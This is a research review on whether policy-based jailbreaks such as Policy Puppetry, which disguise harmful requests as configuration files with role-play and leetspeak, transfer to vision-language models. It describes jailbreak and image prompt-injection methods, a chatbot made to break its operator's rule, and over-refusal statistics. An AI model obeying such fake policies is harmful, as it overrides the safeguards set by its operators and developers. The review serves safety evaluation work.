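# Whether policy-based jailbreaks transfer to models that take images

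## How models read images and learn to refuse

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text. People use VLMs to read receipts, describe photographs and operate software from screenshots. Developers train most of them, as they do text-only chatbots, to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse, and outsiders keep finding them. A policy-based jailbreak imitates the layout of a configuration or policy file so that the model treats an outsider's rules as authoritative. The best-known example, Policy Puppetry, dates from 2025 and uses text. Whether the same weakness appears with images depends on how the model processes them and whether its refusal training also works on image inputs.

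### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a projector maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model writes the answer. This design is called adapter-based because the projector adapts one pretrained network to another. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, report that most modern multimodal models still build on a pretrained encoder.

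Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) works through a very small image as an example. Gemma 4 is a family of open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. The software first resizes the image to 96 by 192 pixels and cuts it into 72 square patches, each 16 pixels on a side. The vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, drawing on all the other patches, so the vector for a patch showing part of a letter can also carry information about the surrounding word. Pooling merges each three-by-three block of patches into one vector, leaving eight for the language model. Real images get many more vectors, up to 1,120 in Gemma 4. Its predecessor, Gemma 3, cuts an 896-by-896 image into 4,096 patches and reduces them to 256 vectors, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

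The projector can be very simple. In Gemma 3 it is a single linear layer, in effect a multiplication by one table of learned numbers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes a two-layer network that also merges four neighbouring vectors into one. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and pictures of text, while keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. It then trained all three parts together on about a trillion more tokens.

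Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a shop sign and types "When does it open?" The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The image vectors join the same sequence, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL they enter the context like the vector of any other token. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, computing probabilities for each token from everything before it, including the image. No separate program has to transcribe the sign. Qwen trained Qwen3-VL on tens of millions of images of text so that it could read them directly. A VLM needs this ability to understand a written request sent as an image.

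Early-fusion models process text and images together from the start, in a single network that takes tokenised text and raw image patches and has almost no parts reserved for either (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*). The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 works this way. It maps each 48-by-48-pixel patch straight into the language model's space with one matrix multiplication of 35 million parameters, while the larger models in the family use an image encoder of 550 million. Chen and colleagues extrapolate that encoder-free models would catch up with encoder-based ones at around 10^22 operations of training compute. That is roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model takes, so the design may well spread.

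Models described as "early fusion" can still have an image encoder, though. Qwen advertises "early fusion training" for its Qwen3.5 models and lists a vision encoder on the same model card. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* also describes Meta's Llama 4 as early-fusion, with an encoder that processes the image before it is combined with the text. Whether a model has an encoder matters for safety research because a weakness in a particular encoder need not exist in a model without one.

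### A finite vocabulary and a nearly continuous image

A language model reads a typed prompt as a sequence of entries from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 262,000 entries in Gemma 4 and 248,320 in Qwen3.5. Text is discrete because nothing lies halfway between two entries. Someone who wants to alter a prompt has to swap one entry for another, and a reader can usually see the change. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, contrasts text tokens, which belong to a finite set, with visual tokens, which are points in R^d, the space of all lists of d real numbers.

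Image input is continuous for practical purposes, although pixels are, strictly speaking, also discrete. An ordinary image file stores red, green and blue at 256 levels each, but an 896-by-896 image holds about 2.4 million such values, and a person would not notice a one-level change in any one of them. The encoder then turns the pixels into real-valued vectors, which can shift by tiny amounts. An experimenter can therefore adjust the input in very fine steps, in millions of places at once. This continuity follows from a design choice. *FuseLIP* (2025), a model that produces joint representations of images and text, instead converts each image into discrete tokens first and adds them to the text vocabulary.

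### How models learn to refuse

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of refusing, so developers train it to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example conversations, including harmful requests followed by refusals, and adjust its parameters until it imitates the example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. According to *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL went through both stages, with part of the reinforcement learning aimed at human preferences. Google DeepMind also removes unsafe model outputs from the data it uses to fine-tune Gemma.

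This training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests but doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 100 times each without a jailbreak. For half of the requests, a judge model counted at least one of the 100 answers as a success. Training a model to refuse more strongly may also make it refuse harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal. Anthropic reports the rates for harmful and harmless requests side by side for its Claude Opus 5. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with results from FORTRESS, a test with an adversarial part and a benign part. Claude Fable 5 scores 96.0% on the adversarial part and 55.1% on the benign part, while the lab's own model, Inkling, scores 78.0% and 95.9%.

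Most of the safety examples used to train many VLMs have probably been text, because the language model is usually trained first and the large collections of harmful requests and refusals were developed for text-only chatbots. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) write that most existing defences assume attacks will be in text, and report that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to harmful intent in images.

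Developers of 2026 models say more about their testing than about their training data. Google DeepMind states that Gemma 4 models of every size produced "minimal policy violations" on both text and image inputs, with no safety filters switched on. Thinking Machines Lab writes that it paid attention to whether Inkling's safety behaviour held across text, audio and images. Neither document gives the share of safety examples that contained an image or a separate refusal score for images. It is reasonable to infer from how these systems were developed that their safety data is mostly text, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of it is for a current model. The statements suggest that image inputs are now a routine part of pre-release testing, so it is risky to assume that a gap found in an older VLM persists. Thinking Machines Lab also acknowledges in the Inkling card that the model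 occasionally complies with role-play and indirectly framed prompts on harmful topics, a description that would fit many text jailbreaks.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial examples

Writers on AI security use these terms loosely, so readers can easily mistake a study of one for evidence about another. In a jailbreak, the person typing wants an answer that the model was trained not to give, and gets it. If a publisher trains a chatbot never to reveal the murderer in its new detective novel, a reader who gets the name by asking for a bedtime story about the arrest has jailbroken it.

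In prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the model is processing, and the user may not know about them. NVIDIA describes a harmless example in which a model was given a photograph of someone in a T-shirt with a line of code for printing "Hello, World". The model treated the code as an instruction and wrote the program. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tests robustness to prompt injection separately from the refusal of harmful requests.

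An adversarial example is an input computed, usually through many small numerical adjustments, to make a network fail. For example, an altered photograph of a cat might look unchanged to a person while an image classifier labels it a bowl of soup. The term describes how an input is made, whereas "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" describe what it does, so a single image can be both an adversarial example and a jailbreak. A policy-based jailbreak is readable text and needs no such computation.

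Computing an adversarial image is easiest with white-box access, which means having the model's weights and its gradients. Gradients show how strongly, and in which direction, each input value affects the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read answers. Open-weight models such as Gemma 4 and Inkling give everyone white-box access. Anyone can also retrain them, and Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that customisation can remove safety training entirely, so refusal is not a durable safeguard for such a release.

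### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a judge scores as answered rather than refused or misunderstood. The name is slightly misleading because the rate counts goals reached, and a goal can count as reached even if only the last of fifty tries works (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*).

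The requests often come from a shared test set. HarmBench (2024) supplies explicit requests for harmful help and a standard framework for evaluating the answers. StrongREJECT, from the same year, pairs a set of forbidden requests with a scoring rule for how useful the answer would be. A judge records whether the model refused (r = 1 if it did, 0 otherwise) and grades the answer from 1 to 5 for specificity, s, and convincingness, c. The score is (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8. An answer with grades of 5 and 3 gets 0.75. A refusal gets 0, and so does an empty answer with two grades of 1, even though the model didn't refuse. StrongREJECT no longer separates current models well. In the Inkling card, nine models all score between 98.0% and 99.8% on it (here higher is safer), but they range from 36.0% to 96.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS.

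Because there can be thousands of answers to read, the judge is usually a program. The crudest kind searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. Other judges are classifiers trained on human ratings, or language models given written instructions. Azulay and colleagues use three language models that vote on a four-grade scale (refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance, compliance). Only the top grade, compliance, counts as a success, and the lowest grade applies if the vote is not decisive.

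The choice of judge can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and scored them in three ways. The rates below are for three of the attacks, averaged over the models.

| Attack | Phrase search | Trained classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Layered fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
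| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight by phrase search and last by the StrongREJECT instructions. On Vicuna, one of the three models, 31 of the 50 reviewed answers only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses nor helps. The fiction row shows that the language-model judge is not always stricter than phrase search.

The success rate also depends on the number of tries. Under best-of-k scoring, a request counts as a success if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 10% chance per attempt becomes 41% under best-of-five, the rule that Azulay and colleagues follow, and a 1% chance becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from,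 while its rival scored 31% with only one. In their own experiment, they gave a Llama 2 model plain harmful requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary widely, and reached 83% without any jailbreak.

Test sets differ in how harmful their requests are. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a collection of 160 supposedly forbidden requests that included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the collection with no attack applied, so a high answer rate on such a set reflects the questions as much as the model.

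Percentages from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless the requests, the judge, the number of tries and the model settings all match. A study that gives the same model the same requests as text and as images, and scores both in the same way, avoids most of these problems, but its judge may still be less reliable on one than on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each comply with exactly half of the harmful requests. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both can still score one at 60% and the other at 46%, because its mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second. The same could happen between text and images. When the judges in the study by Azulay and colleagues disagreed, the most common split, at 35.4% of cases, was over whether the model had complied or had misunderstood the task, and a model that misreads a picture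 would be expected to misunderstand the task.

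## What a policy-based jailbreak is

Companies that build on a language model often give it standing instructions in a file with labelled settings for permitted topics, tone and the layout of its answers. A policy-based jailbreak imitates such a file, but an ordinary user types it into the chat, so it has no more authority than the user's other messages.

McCauley, Yeung and colleagues at HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI systems, introduced Policy Puppetry in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (24 April 2025). Their prompts resemble XML, INI or JSON files, which programs use for settings and data. Such a prompt need not contain an obvious command to ignore earlier instructions. Simple keyword filters can miss it for this reason, according to *PICO* (2025), a proposal for keeping trusted instructions apart from user text.

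### Three ingredients

The full version of Policy Puppetry combines a policy-like format with a fictional role and disguised spelling. The format presents the user's wishes as settings, and the role makes the answer part of a story. The spelling, known as leetspeak, replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, as in "ch33s3" for "cheese".

McCauley and colleagues also demonstrate the format without fiction or disguised spelling. They instructed a healthcare chatbot to give a fixed refusal to every request for medical advice, and a policy-style message got it to produce a treatment plan. That rule came from the chatbot's operator, and general-purpose chatbots routinely answer medical questions. To get material on weapons and other subjects that developers train models to refuse, they added fiction and disguised spelling. Their report therefore shows that the format alone can override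 an operator's rule, but gives no result for the format alone against a trained refusal.

### HiddenLayer's evidence

The authors claim that the attack is universal, meaning it works for many different requests on the same model, and that it transfers from one model to another. Their table lists 21 models and products from eight providers, with "Yes" for every one. The entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview add "with minor adjustments". These three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the authors found them slightly more resistant. DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, has an unqualified "Yes".

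The adjustments were rewrites of the request inside the template, which the paper describes as "quite a bit more complex" for o1 and Gemini 2.5. Finding a template that someone has to tailor to the model is a weaker result than finding one prompt that works on every model. The paper acknowledges the difference, claiming only that a single unmodified prompt works on "almost all" models.

The report omits success rates, the number of requests tried, the number of attempts per request and the method for judging answers. A model that complied once in fifty attempts would get the same "Yes" as one that complied every time. A single success can be weak evidence that a jailbreak works, because when Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests without a jailbreak, phrase search counted at least one success for every request.

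HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in the result. The authors argue that language models cannot monitor themselves for dangerous content, and they recommend the company's own detection platform. Outside tests are therefore desirable, but the commercial interest is a poor reason to dismiss the finding, because the authors published enough detail for others to check it. Early press coverage did not check it. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*, for instance, relays the company's results without testing them.

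Several of the 21 models accept images, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. But the published prompts are all text, so a "Yes" for one of these models doesn't show how it would respond to an image of the same policy.

### Independent tests and the models of 2026

In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) tested HiddenLayer's released Policy Puppetry template on five open-weight reasoning models as a baseline for their own attacks. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the template succeeded on 1.4% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 0% for plain requests, and on 28.5% of HarmBench requests. The paper says Policy Puppetry stayed below 10% on the gpt-oss models, which is inconsistent with its HarmBench figure. That figure may be too high, because each rate is an average over four judges, one of them a phrase search. The paper's separate harm score for HarmBench,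 11.8 out of 100, also suggests that it is too high.

The template did better on smaller or less guarded models. Its HarmBench harm score was 21.0 on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 33.0 on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 37.9 on a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1. Chen and colleagues do not give scores for plain requests to compare with these three, so it is hard to tell how much the template added. This is a partial replication at best. The gpt-oss models came out about four months after HiddenLayer's report, so OpenAI had time to train against the published prompt, but it is unknown whether it did.

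No independent test of the original template on the flagship models of 2026 appears to be public. The nearest evidence is *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI combined 67 techniques in 1,500 ways. The techniques included policy impersonation, structured data formats and typographic images (images of readable text). The team mostly adapted published prompts instead of copying them, because it expected companies to have patched the exact wording of widely shared ones. It counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

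In July 2026, none of the 1,500 combinations was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But of the 500 combinations that an experienced tester had chosen by hand, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two other flagship models. New combinations of old techniques could therefore still defeat some current models, but a claim that such attacks defeat "all major" models would no longer hold.

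These counts do not isolate policy framing. The chart of individual techniques labels them with numbers instead of names, so readers cannot tell how much policy impersonation contributed. Each combination could also include one conversion of the text, for example into an image, so the pool may have contained policy-style text as images. The published counts do not list such cases separately.

### Which ingredient does the work

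Policy format, role-play and ciphers are different techniques, even when one prompt uses all of them. A policy format changes who the instructions appear to come from. Role-play gives the model a reason to answer, since a character in a story may do things the model would not. A cipher hides the wording of the request in altered letters or in a picture. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks from a red-teaming challenge, likewise puts impersonation and fiction in one family and encoding and obfuscation in another. Participants used impersonation or fiction in 51.0% of the dialogues. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of any family, at 9.4%.

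In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) measured several similar components separately. They sent 32 harmful requests to two leading models of the time and labelled the answers by hand.

| Technique | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Disguised spelling | 9% | 0% |
| Rules against typical refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| Request for an answer in JSON | 34% | 9% |
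| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| A combination of several simple techniques | 94% | 81% |

Disguised spelling achieved little by itself. The role-play prompt worked three times in four on GPT-4 but never on Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. That training did not protect Claude from the combination. Asking for an answer in JSON differs from presenting a false policy, so the table is only weak evidence about the format.

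Disguises that follow a fixed rule have become even less effective. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), roughly 50,000 attempts per model with static obfuscation templates produced 80 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 from Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Disguised spelling probably helps against such models only in combination with something else, if it helps at all.

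*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that combining techniques had a large effect on gpt-oss-20b. A structured layout alone succeeded 14.3% of the time. Adding a request that the model rate its own answer raised this to 71.4%, and adding an expert persona as well made no further difference. The evidence is weaker than the decimals suggest, because the study used 70 prompts in seven categories and the percentages correspond exactly to one and five successful categories out of seven.

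McCauley and colleagues write that no particular policy language is necessary, as long as the model can interpret the text as policy. Research on prompt injection offers some support. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attackers inserted imitation separators into JSON data that an agent was reading. A conventional program would have rejected these separators as invalid, but the attacks still succeeded between 35.8% and 43.3% of the time. Models seem to respond to text that resembles the expected format, even when its syntax is invalid. Attacks with a consistent structure succeeded more often (31.3% to 43.3% of the time, depending on the model) than inconsistent ones (11.8% to 20.0%).

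Structure can also work against an attacker. In *ToolHazard* (2026), instructions hidden in a software tool's output succeeded substantially more often when the output was free-form text than when it was JSON or YAML. The suggested reason is that a structured format partly marks its contents as data. In those tests the legitimate system supplied the structure around the attacker's text, but in a policy-based jailbreak the attacker writes both. A format may therefore help or hinder an attack, depending on what it implies about the source and purpose of the text.

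On this evidence, Policy Puppetry's success against trained refusals probably comes more from its combination of techniques than from the policy format. The format may matter more against an operator's rules. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would remove one technique at a time while keeping the model and the requests the same.

### Why a model might obey a false policy

Developers train many models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take priority when they conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a version with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, at the top, followed by the user's message, conversation history and tool output. Applying the ranking is difficult because the same words can be information in one context and an instruction in another. For example, an email that a model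 reads for a user may be just content, or it may amount to a request to share project details that the model must keep internal under the system prompt.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) says a jailbreak can be a failure of this hierarchy if it leads the model to act against higher-priority instructions. McCauley and colleagues describe Policy Puppetry as the first bypass to work on almost all frontier models since developers adopted hierarchy training. Models typically learn to follow the hierarchy in training, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several recent evaluations in which this learned behavior proved brittle. There are three main possible explanations for why a false policy might get past the hierarchy, and they lead to different expectations about images.

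**Competing objectives.** Wei and colleagues point out that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and that a prompt can make these aims conflict. A false policy with detailed rules about the answer gives the model many instructions that a refusal would break. The content of the rules matters. When Wei and colleagues changed the rules from forbidding refusal wording to encouraging apologies, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero.

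If this is the main explanation, a picture of a policy should work about as well as the typed version, provided the model reads the text correctly and treats it as instructions. Reading errors would lower the success rate somewhat. Making the text look like a policy should add little in either medium, because the same rules in ordinary sentences would create the same conflict.

**Mismatched generalisation** arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of input than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in a form it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Requests in Base64 succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3% on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers in 91% of cases, largely because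 it could not decode the requests.

*From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks, extends both of these explanations to models that take images. Mismatched generalisation predicts that a policy shown as a picture could succeed more often than the same policy as text, if the model reads images well and most of its safety examples were text. This advantage should shrink as developers add images to their safety training. A plainly worded harmful request should also succeed more often as an image, so a high success rate for a pictured policy would not by itself show that the policy framing was responsible.

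**Weak separation between operator and user.** Chat systems tag each piece of text to mark whether it comes from the operator, the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models judge the source largely by how the text sounds. They trained simple classifiers to recognise each tag's effect on a model's internal activity, using identical text under every tag so that the classifiers could not rely on style. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave the model's reasoning an average score of 85% as reasoning when the tags were correct, and the same score after the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text.

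Ye and colleagues also tested whether style affects behaviour. They inserted forged reasoning into prompts, then rewrote it to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic phrasing. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) reviews related earlier findings that models often disregarded the priority of system prompts over user messages but complied readily with wording that suggested authority or expertise. By extension, a user's message that reads like an operator's policy could receive some of the operator's authority. This is an inference, because the attacks Ye and colleagues ran imitated reasoning and user commands, not policy files.

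This explanation gives the least certain prediction for pictures. A policy keeps its wording when it is turned into an image, so a pictured policy should still succeed more often than a pictured request in plain words. But a model may also have learned to treat text in an image as something to describe, like the text on a shop sign, and the policy would then lose the authority its wording gives it. The classifiers in the study by Ye and colleagues examined only text, and it is an open question whether image vectors carry the same cues about who is speaking. Because all three explanations can be partly true, distinguishing them would require success rates for pictured policies as well as for the same requests in plain wording, both typed and pictured.

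## What transfer to images would mean

Researchers use "transfer" for several properties of a jailbreak, and an attack such as Policy Puppetry could have some of them without the others. A claim about transfer to images also depends on what the image contains, because a photographed page of rules and a pattern of altered pixels would act on a model in different ways.

### Universality, cross-model transfer and cross-modality transfer

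Universality is about whether an attack works across different requests to the same model. Cross-model transfer means an attack made for one model works on another, and cross-modality transfer means an attack that works in one kind of input, such as text, also works in another, such as images. HiddenLayer claims only universality and cross-model transfer for Policy Puppetry. It defines a universal attack as one that can extract any kind of harmful content from a model, which is stricter than FAR.AI's 75% threshold. An attack with the same success rates could therefore count as universal under FAR.AI's standard but not under HiddenLayer's.

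An experiment on prompt injection shows how these properties can occur separately. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in documents, gave the documents to six models as text or as page images, and asked questions about them. One command was to append a marker to the answer, another to put the answer in a particular format, and another to replace it with a fixed phrase.

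In text, the formatting command worked more than 60% of the time on five of the six models, so it transferred across models. But planting a command in a document did not work reliably with every command. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the formatting command 89% of the time and the replacement command only 4% of the time.

The replacement command transferred from text to images on only one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which followed it 99% of the time in text and 78% in images. No other model followed the image version more than 2% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed each of the three commands more than 70% of the time in text, but in images it obeyed only the replacement command more than 12% of the time. Success across many requests in text therefore doesn't guarantee the same range in images. The results show that success across requests and transfer to images are separable, but they provide little evidence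 about refusals because the commands were harmless.

A jailbreak can also be universal, meaning that it works for many requests, without transferring to other models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes optimised images that were universal on the models used to prepare them but mostly failed on others. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats universality and transfer as separate goals and reports achieving both.

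Whether an attack transfers also depends on whether "the same attack" means the same words or the same approach with new words. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into images before the model reads it. On Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, attack wording that an automated search had tuned for text succeeded 92.9% of the time as text but 14.3% of the time as an image. Wording tuned for images succeeded 56.1% of the time, so testing only the original words would have made the model look much safer than it was. In another test, on GPT-5.4 mini, however, the best wording found for text succeeded more often as an image (21.3%) than the best wording found by searching with images (4.0%).

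### Three questions about pictures

In the simplest case, the attacker supplies the policy file as a picture, and transfer would mean that the same text still works as a jailbreak.

A case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) comes close to testing a policy-based jailbreak in an image. A tester tried to manipulate an AI agent by putting instructions inside an image, faking configuration overrides, and claiming special privileges in JSON and XML tags. The agent refused each time and described the image as a variant of an earlier text attack. However, the tester apparently used the image and the configuration text in separate attempts, and one agent's refusals are not enough to estimate a success rate.

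A picture can also look official without containing a policy file. A letterhead, a stamp or the boxes of a form might suggest authority, as tags and settings do in text. It is hard to isolate whether visual layout can have the same effect as the policy format, because changing the layout often changes what the model can read. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, found this problem in two of their own experiments. They had meant to vary the number of tiles in a composite image, but had also varied whether the harmful request was visible. When they kept its visibility fixed, they found no detectable effect of layout.

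Pictures of official documents pose a similar problem. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of jailbreak tests for VLMs, found that images of authorisation documents made harmful requests more successful. Such an image has an official appearance, readable words and a message that someone has given permission, so the result does not show which of these mattered.

An adversarial image may contain no readable words. The question is then whether optimised pixels can make a model stop refusing, as a policy can. Because the image contains no policy text, explanations based on the policy's rules, format or tone no longer apply. The harmful request can also be typed beside the image, in which case the model has no difficulty reading it. Such an attack would show that images can weaken refusals, but it would be poor evidence about policy framing.

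The answers to these questions could differ for the same model. A model that reads documents well might follow a policy shown in an image but be unaffected by an adversarial image made using another model.

### Reading the request and complying with it

A written request sent as an image can fail because the model misreads it or because the model reads it and refuses. The attack success rate (ASR) combines the two:

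ASR = P(model reads the request) × P(model complies, given that it read it)

This assumes that a model never gives the requested help by accident when it misreads the request, which is reasonable if the judge compares each answer with the original request.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads every typed request and complies with 20% of them, so its ASR for text is 20%. It reads only 60% of the same requests as images but complies with half of those, so its ASR for images is 60% × 50% = 30%. The ASR is only 10 percentage points higher for images, but compliance with requests the model has read is 30 points higher.

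The invented model would also become less safe if it got better at reading images. If it could read every image and its compliance stayed at 50%, its ASR for images would rise from 0.30 to 0.50. Azulay and colleagues suggest that some of their own visual attacks failed because the models had limited visual reasoning, so the attacks could become more effective as models improve.

Wang and colleagues measured both parts on 16 VLMs, using 130,560 responses to typed instructions and the same number to instructions shown in images. A judge model marked each response for harmfulness and for whether the VLM had misunderstood the task.

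| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Task understood | 99.63% | 95.86% |
| Success when understood | 50.89% | 42.34% |
| Overall ASR | 50.70% | 40.59% |

If the models had understood images as reliably as text, the ASR for images would have risen by only about 1.6 points. The other 8.5 points of the gap arose because these models, unlike the invented one, complied less often on average with tasks they understood when the request was an image.

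"Understood" only approximates "read", though, because the judge also counted a response as a misunderstanding if the model merely transcribed the image. Such a model has read the words but has not treated them as a request. This distinction is important for a pictured policy, which a model may read correctly but treat as a document to copy out.

Asking a model to transcribe an image can also mislead as a test of reading, although it seems more direct. A model can score low because it read a command and followed it instead of copying it. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to copy out the replacement command from a text document, it obeyed the command in 89 of 90 cases.

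They also ran a more informative check on the same model by giving it machine transcripts of the page images, errors included, as ordinary text. The model followed the appending and formatting commands 71% of the time in the original text, 42% in the transcripts and 1% in the images. Transcription errors can explain some of the loss, but most of the drop from 42% to 1% must have another cause, unless the model read the pages far less accurately than the transcription software did.

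### The comparison that would answer the question

A direct test of policy framing would send the same requests to the same model in four versions: plain text, policy-framed text, a picture of the plain text, and a picture of the policy-framed text. One judge would score all the answers. The gain from policy framing is the attack success rate with the framing minus the rate without it. The test would compare this gain in images with the gain in text.

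Comparing only the typed policy with the pictured policy does not give this quantity, as two invented models illustrate.

| Invented example | Plain | Policy-framed | Gain from framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, text | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
| Model A, image | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Model B, text | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Model B, image | 2% | 32% | 30 points |

When requests are given as pictures instead of text, the policy framing loses two-thirds of its effect on Model A and none on Model B. The success rates for policy-framed requests alone are misleading, because they rise from 35% to 40% on Model A and fall from 40% to 32% on Model B. The rate rises on Model A because that model refuses fewer pictured requests of any kind.

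Real models could well behave like Model A. Zhang and colleagues argue that refusing harmful content and following instructions are distinct behaviours, and that both are weaker for images. Weaker refusal would make plain requests succeed more often when shown as images, but weaker instruction-following would reduce how much adding a policy to the image helps, because the policy works only if the model follows its rules. These effects push the ASR for a policy shown as an image in opposite directions, so they can't be separated using that ASR alone.

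The four versions would need further controls. A policy file is longer than a one-line request, so in an image of fixed size its letters have to be smaller. In one test by Liu and colleagues, larger type made Qwen3-VL-8B follow the pictured replacement command over 25 percentage points more often. An experimenter should therefore check separately how well the model reads the text in plain and policy-framed pictures. Another control would rewrite the policy's rules as ordinary sentences, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the rules.

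The typed message beside the picture also needs to be the same. In most research on prompt injection, the picture represents a document the model should not trust. In a jailbreak, the user sends the picture and can tell the model to act on it. Liu and colleagues found that the user's permission can matter more than the medium. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite seldom followed commands in a picture when the user prohibited it, but always followed them when the user allowed it. Prompt injection results may therefore underestimate how well a policy in a picture would work when the user vouches for it.

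The number of attempts can also change the answer. With one attempt, the appending command's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B was about 37 percentage points lower in images than in text. When Liu and colleagues allowed eight differently worded attempts, the gap was about 3 points. The answer can also depend on whether a study compares gains in percentage points or in proportion. A rise from 2% to 10% is smaller in points than a rise from 40% to 60%, but larger in proportion (fivefold rather than 1.5-fold). Publishing all four rates would let readers make either comparison.

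### The nearest existing studies

No published study appears to have made this four-way comparison for policy-based jailbreaks. The closest is *MMJailBench*, in which Wang and colleagues combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing them, five kinds of accompanying image, and instructions given either as text or inside an image. None of the framings is a policy file, though three (a system role, a structured form to complete, and code) share features with one. The study also has no unframed version of the requests, so readers cannot calculate the gain from framing in either medium.

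The published results give the success rate for each framing and for each medium, but not for each framing in each medium. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the success rate varied by 90.8 points between framings and by only 0.8 points between text and images. The small difference between media could mean that every framing worked about equally well in both, or that some worked better in text and others in images, and the differences cancelled out in the average.

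*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) has a similar gap. Its statistical analysis estimates the effects of the attack strategy and of the medium, and allows the effect of the medium to differ between models. But it assumes that a strategy has the same effect in text-only and multimodal prompts, which is what the four-way comparison would test.

Zhang and colleagues showed models policy-like text as images. Several of their seven attack templates imitate system messages or required data formats. But in their tests of tool-using agents, they counted an attack as successful if any of the seven templates worked, so the overall rates do not show what each template contributed. They also did not test a plain version of the commands for comparison.

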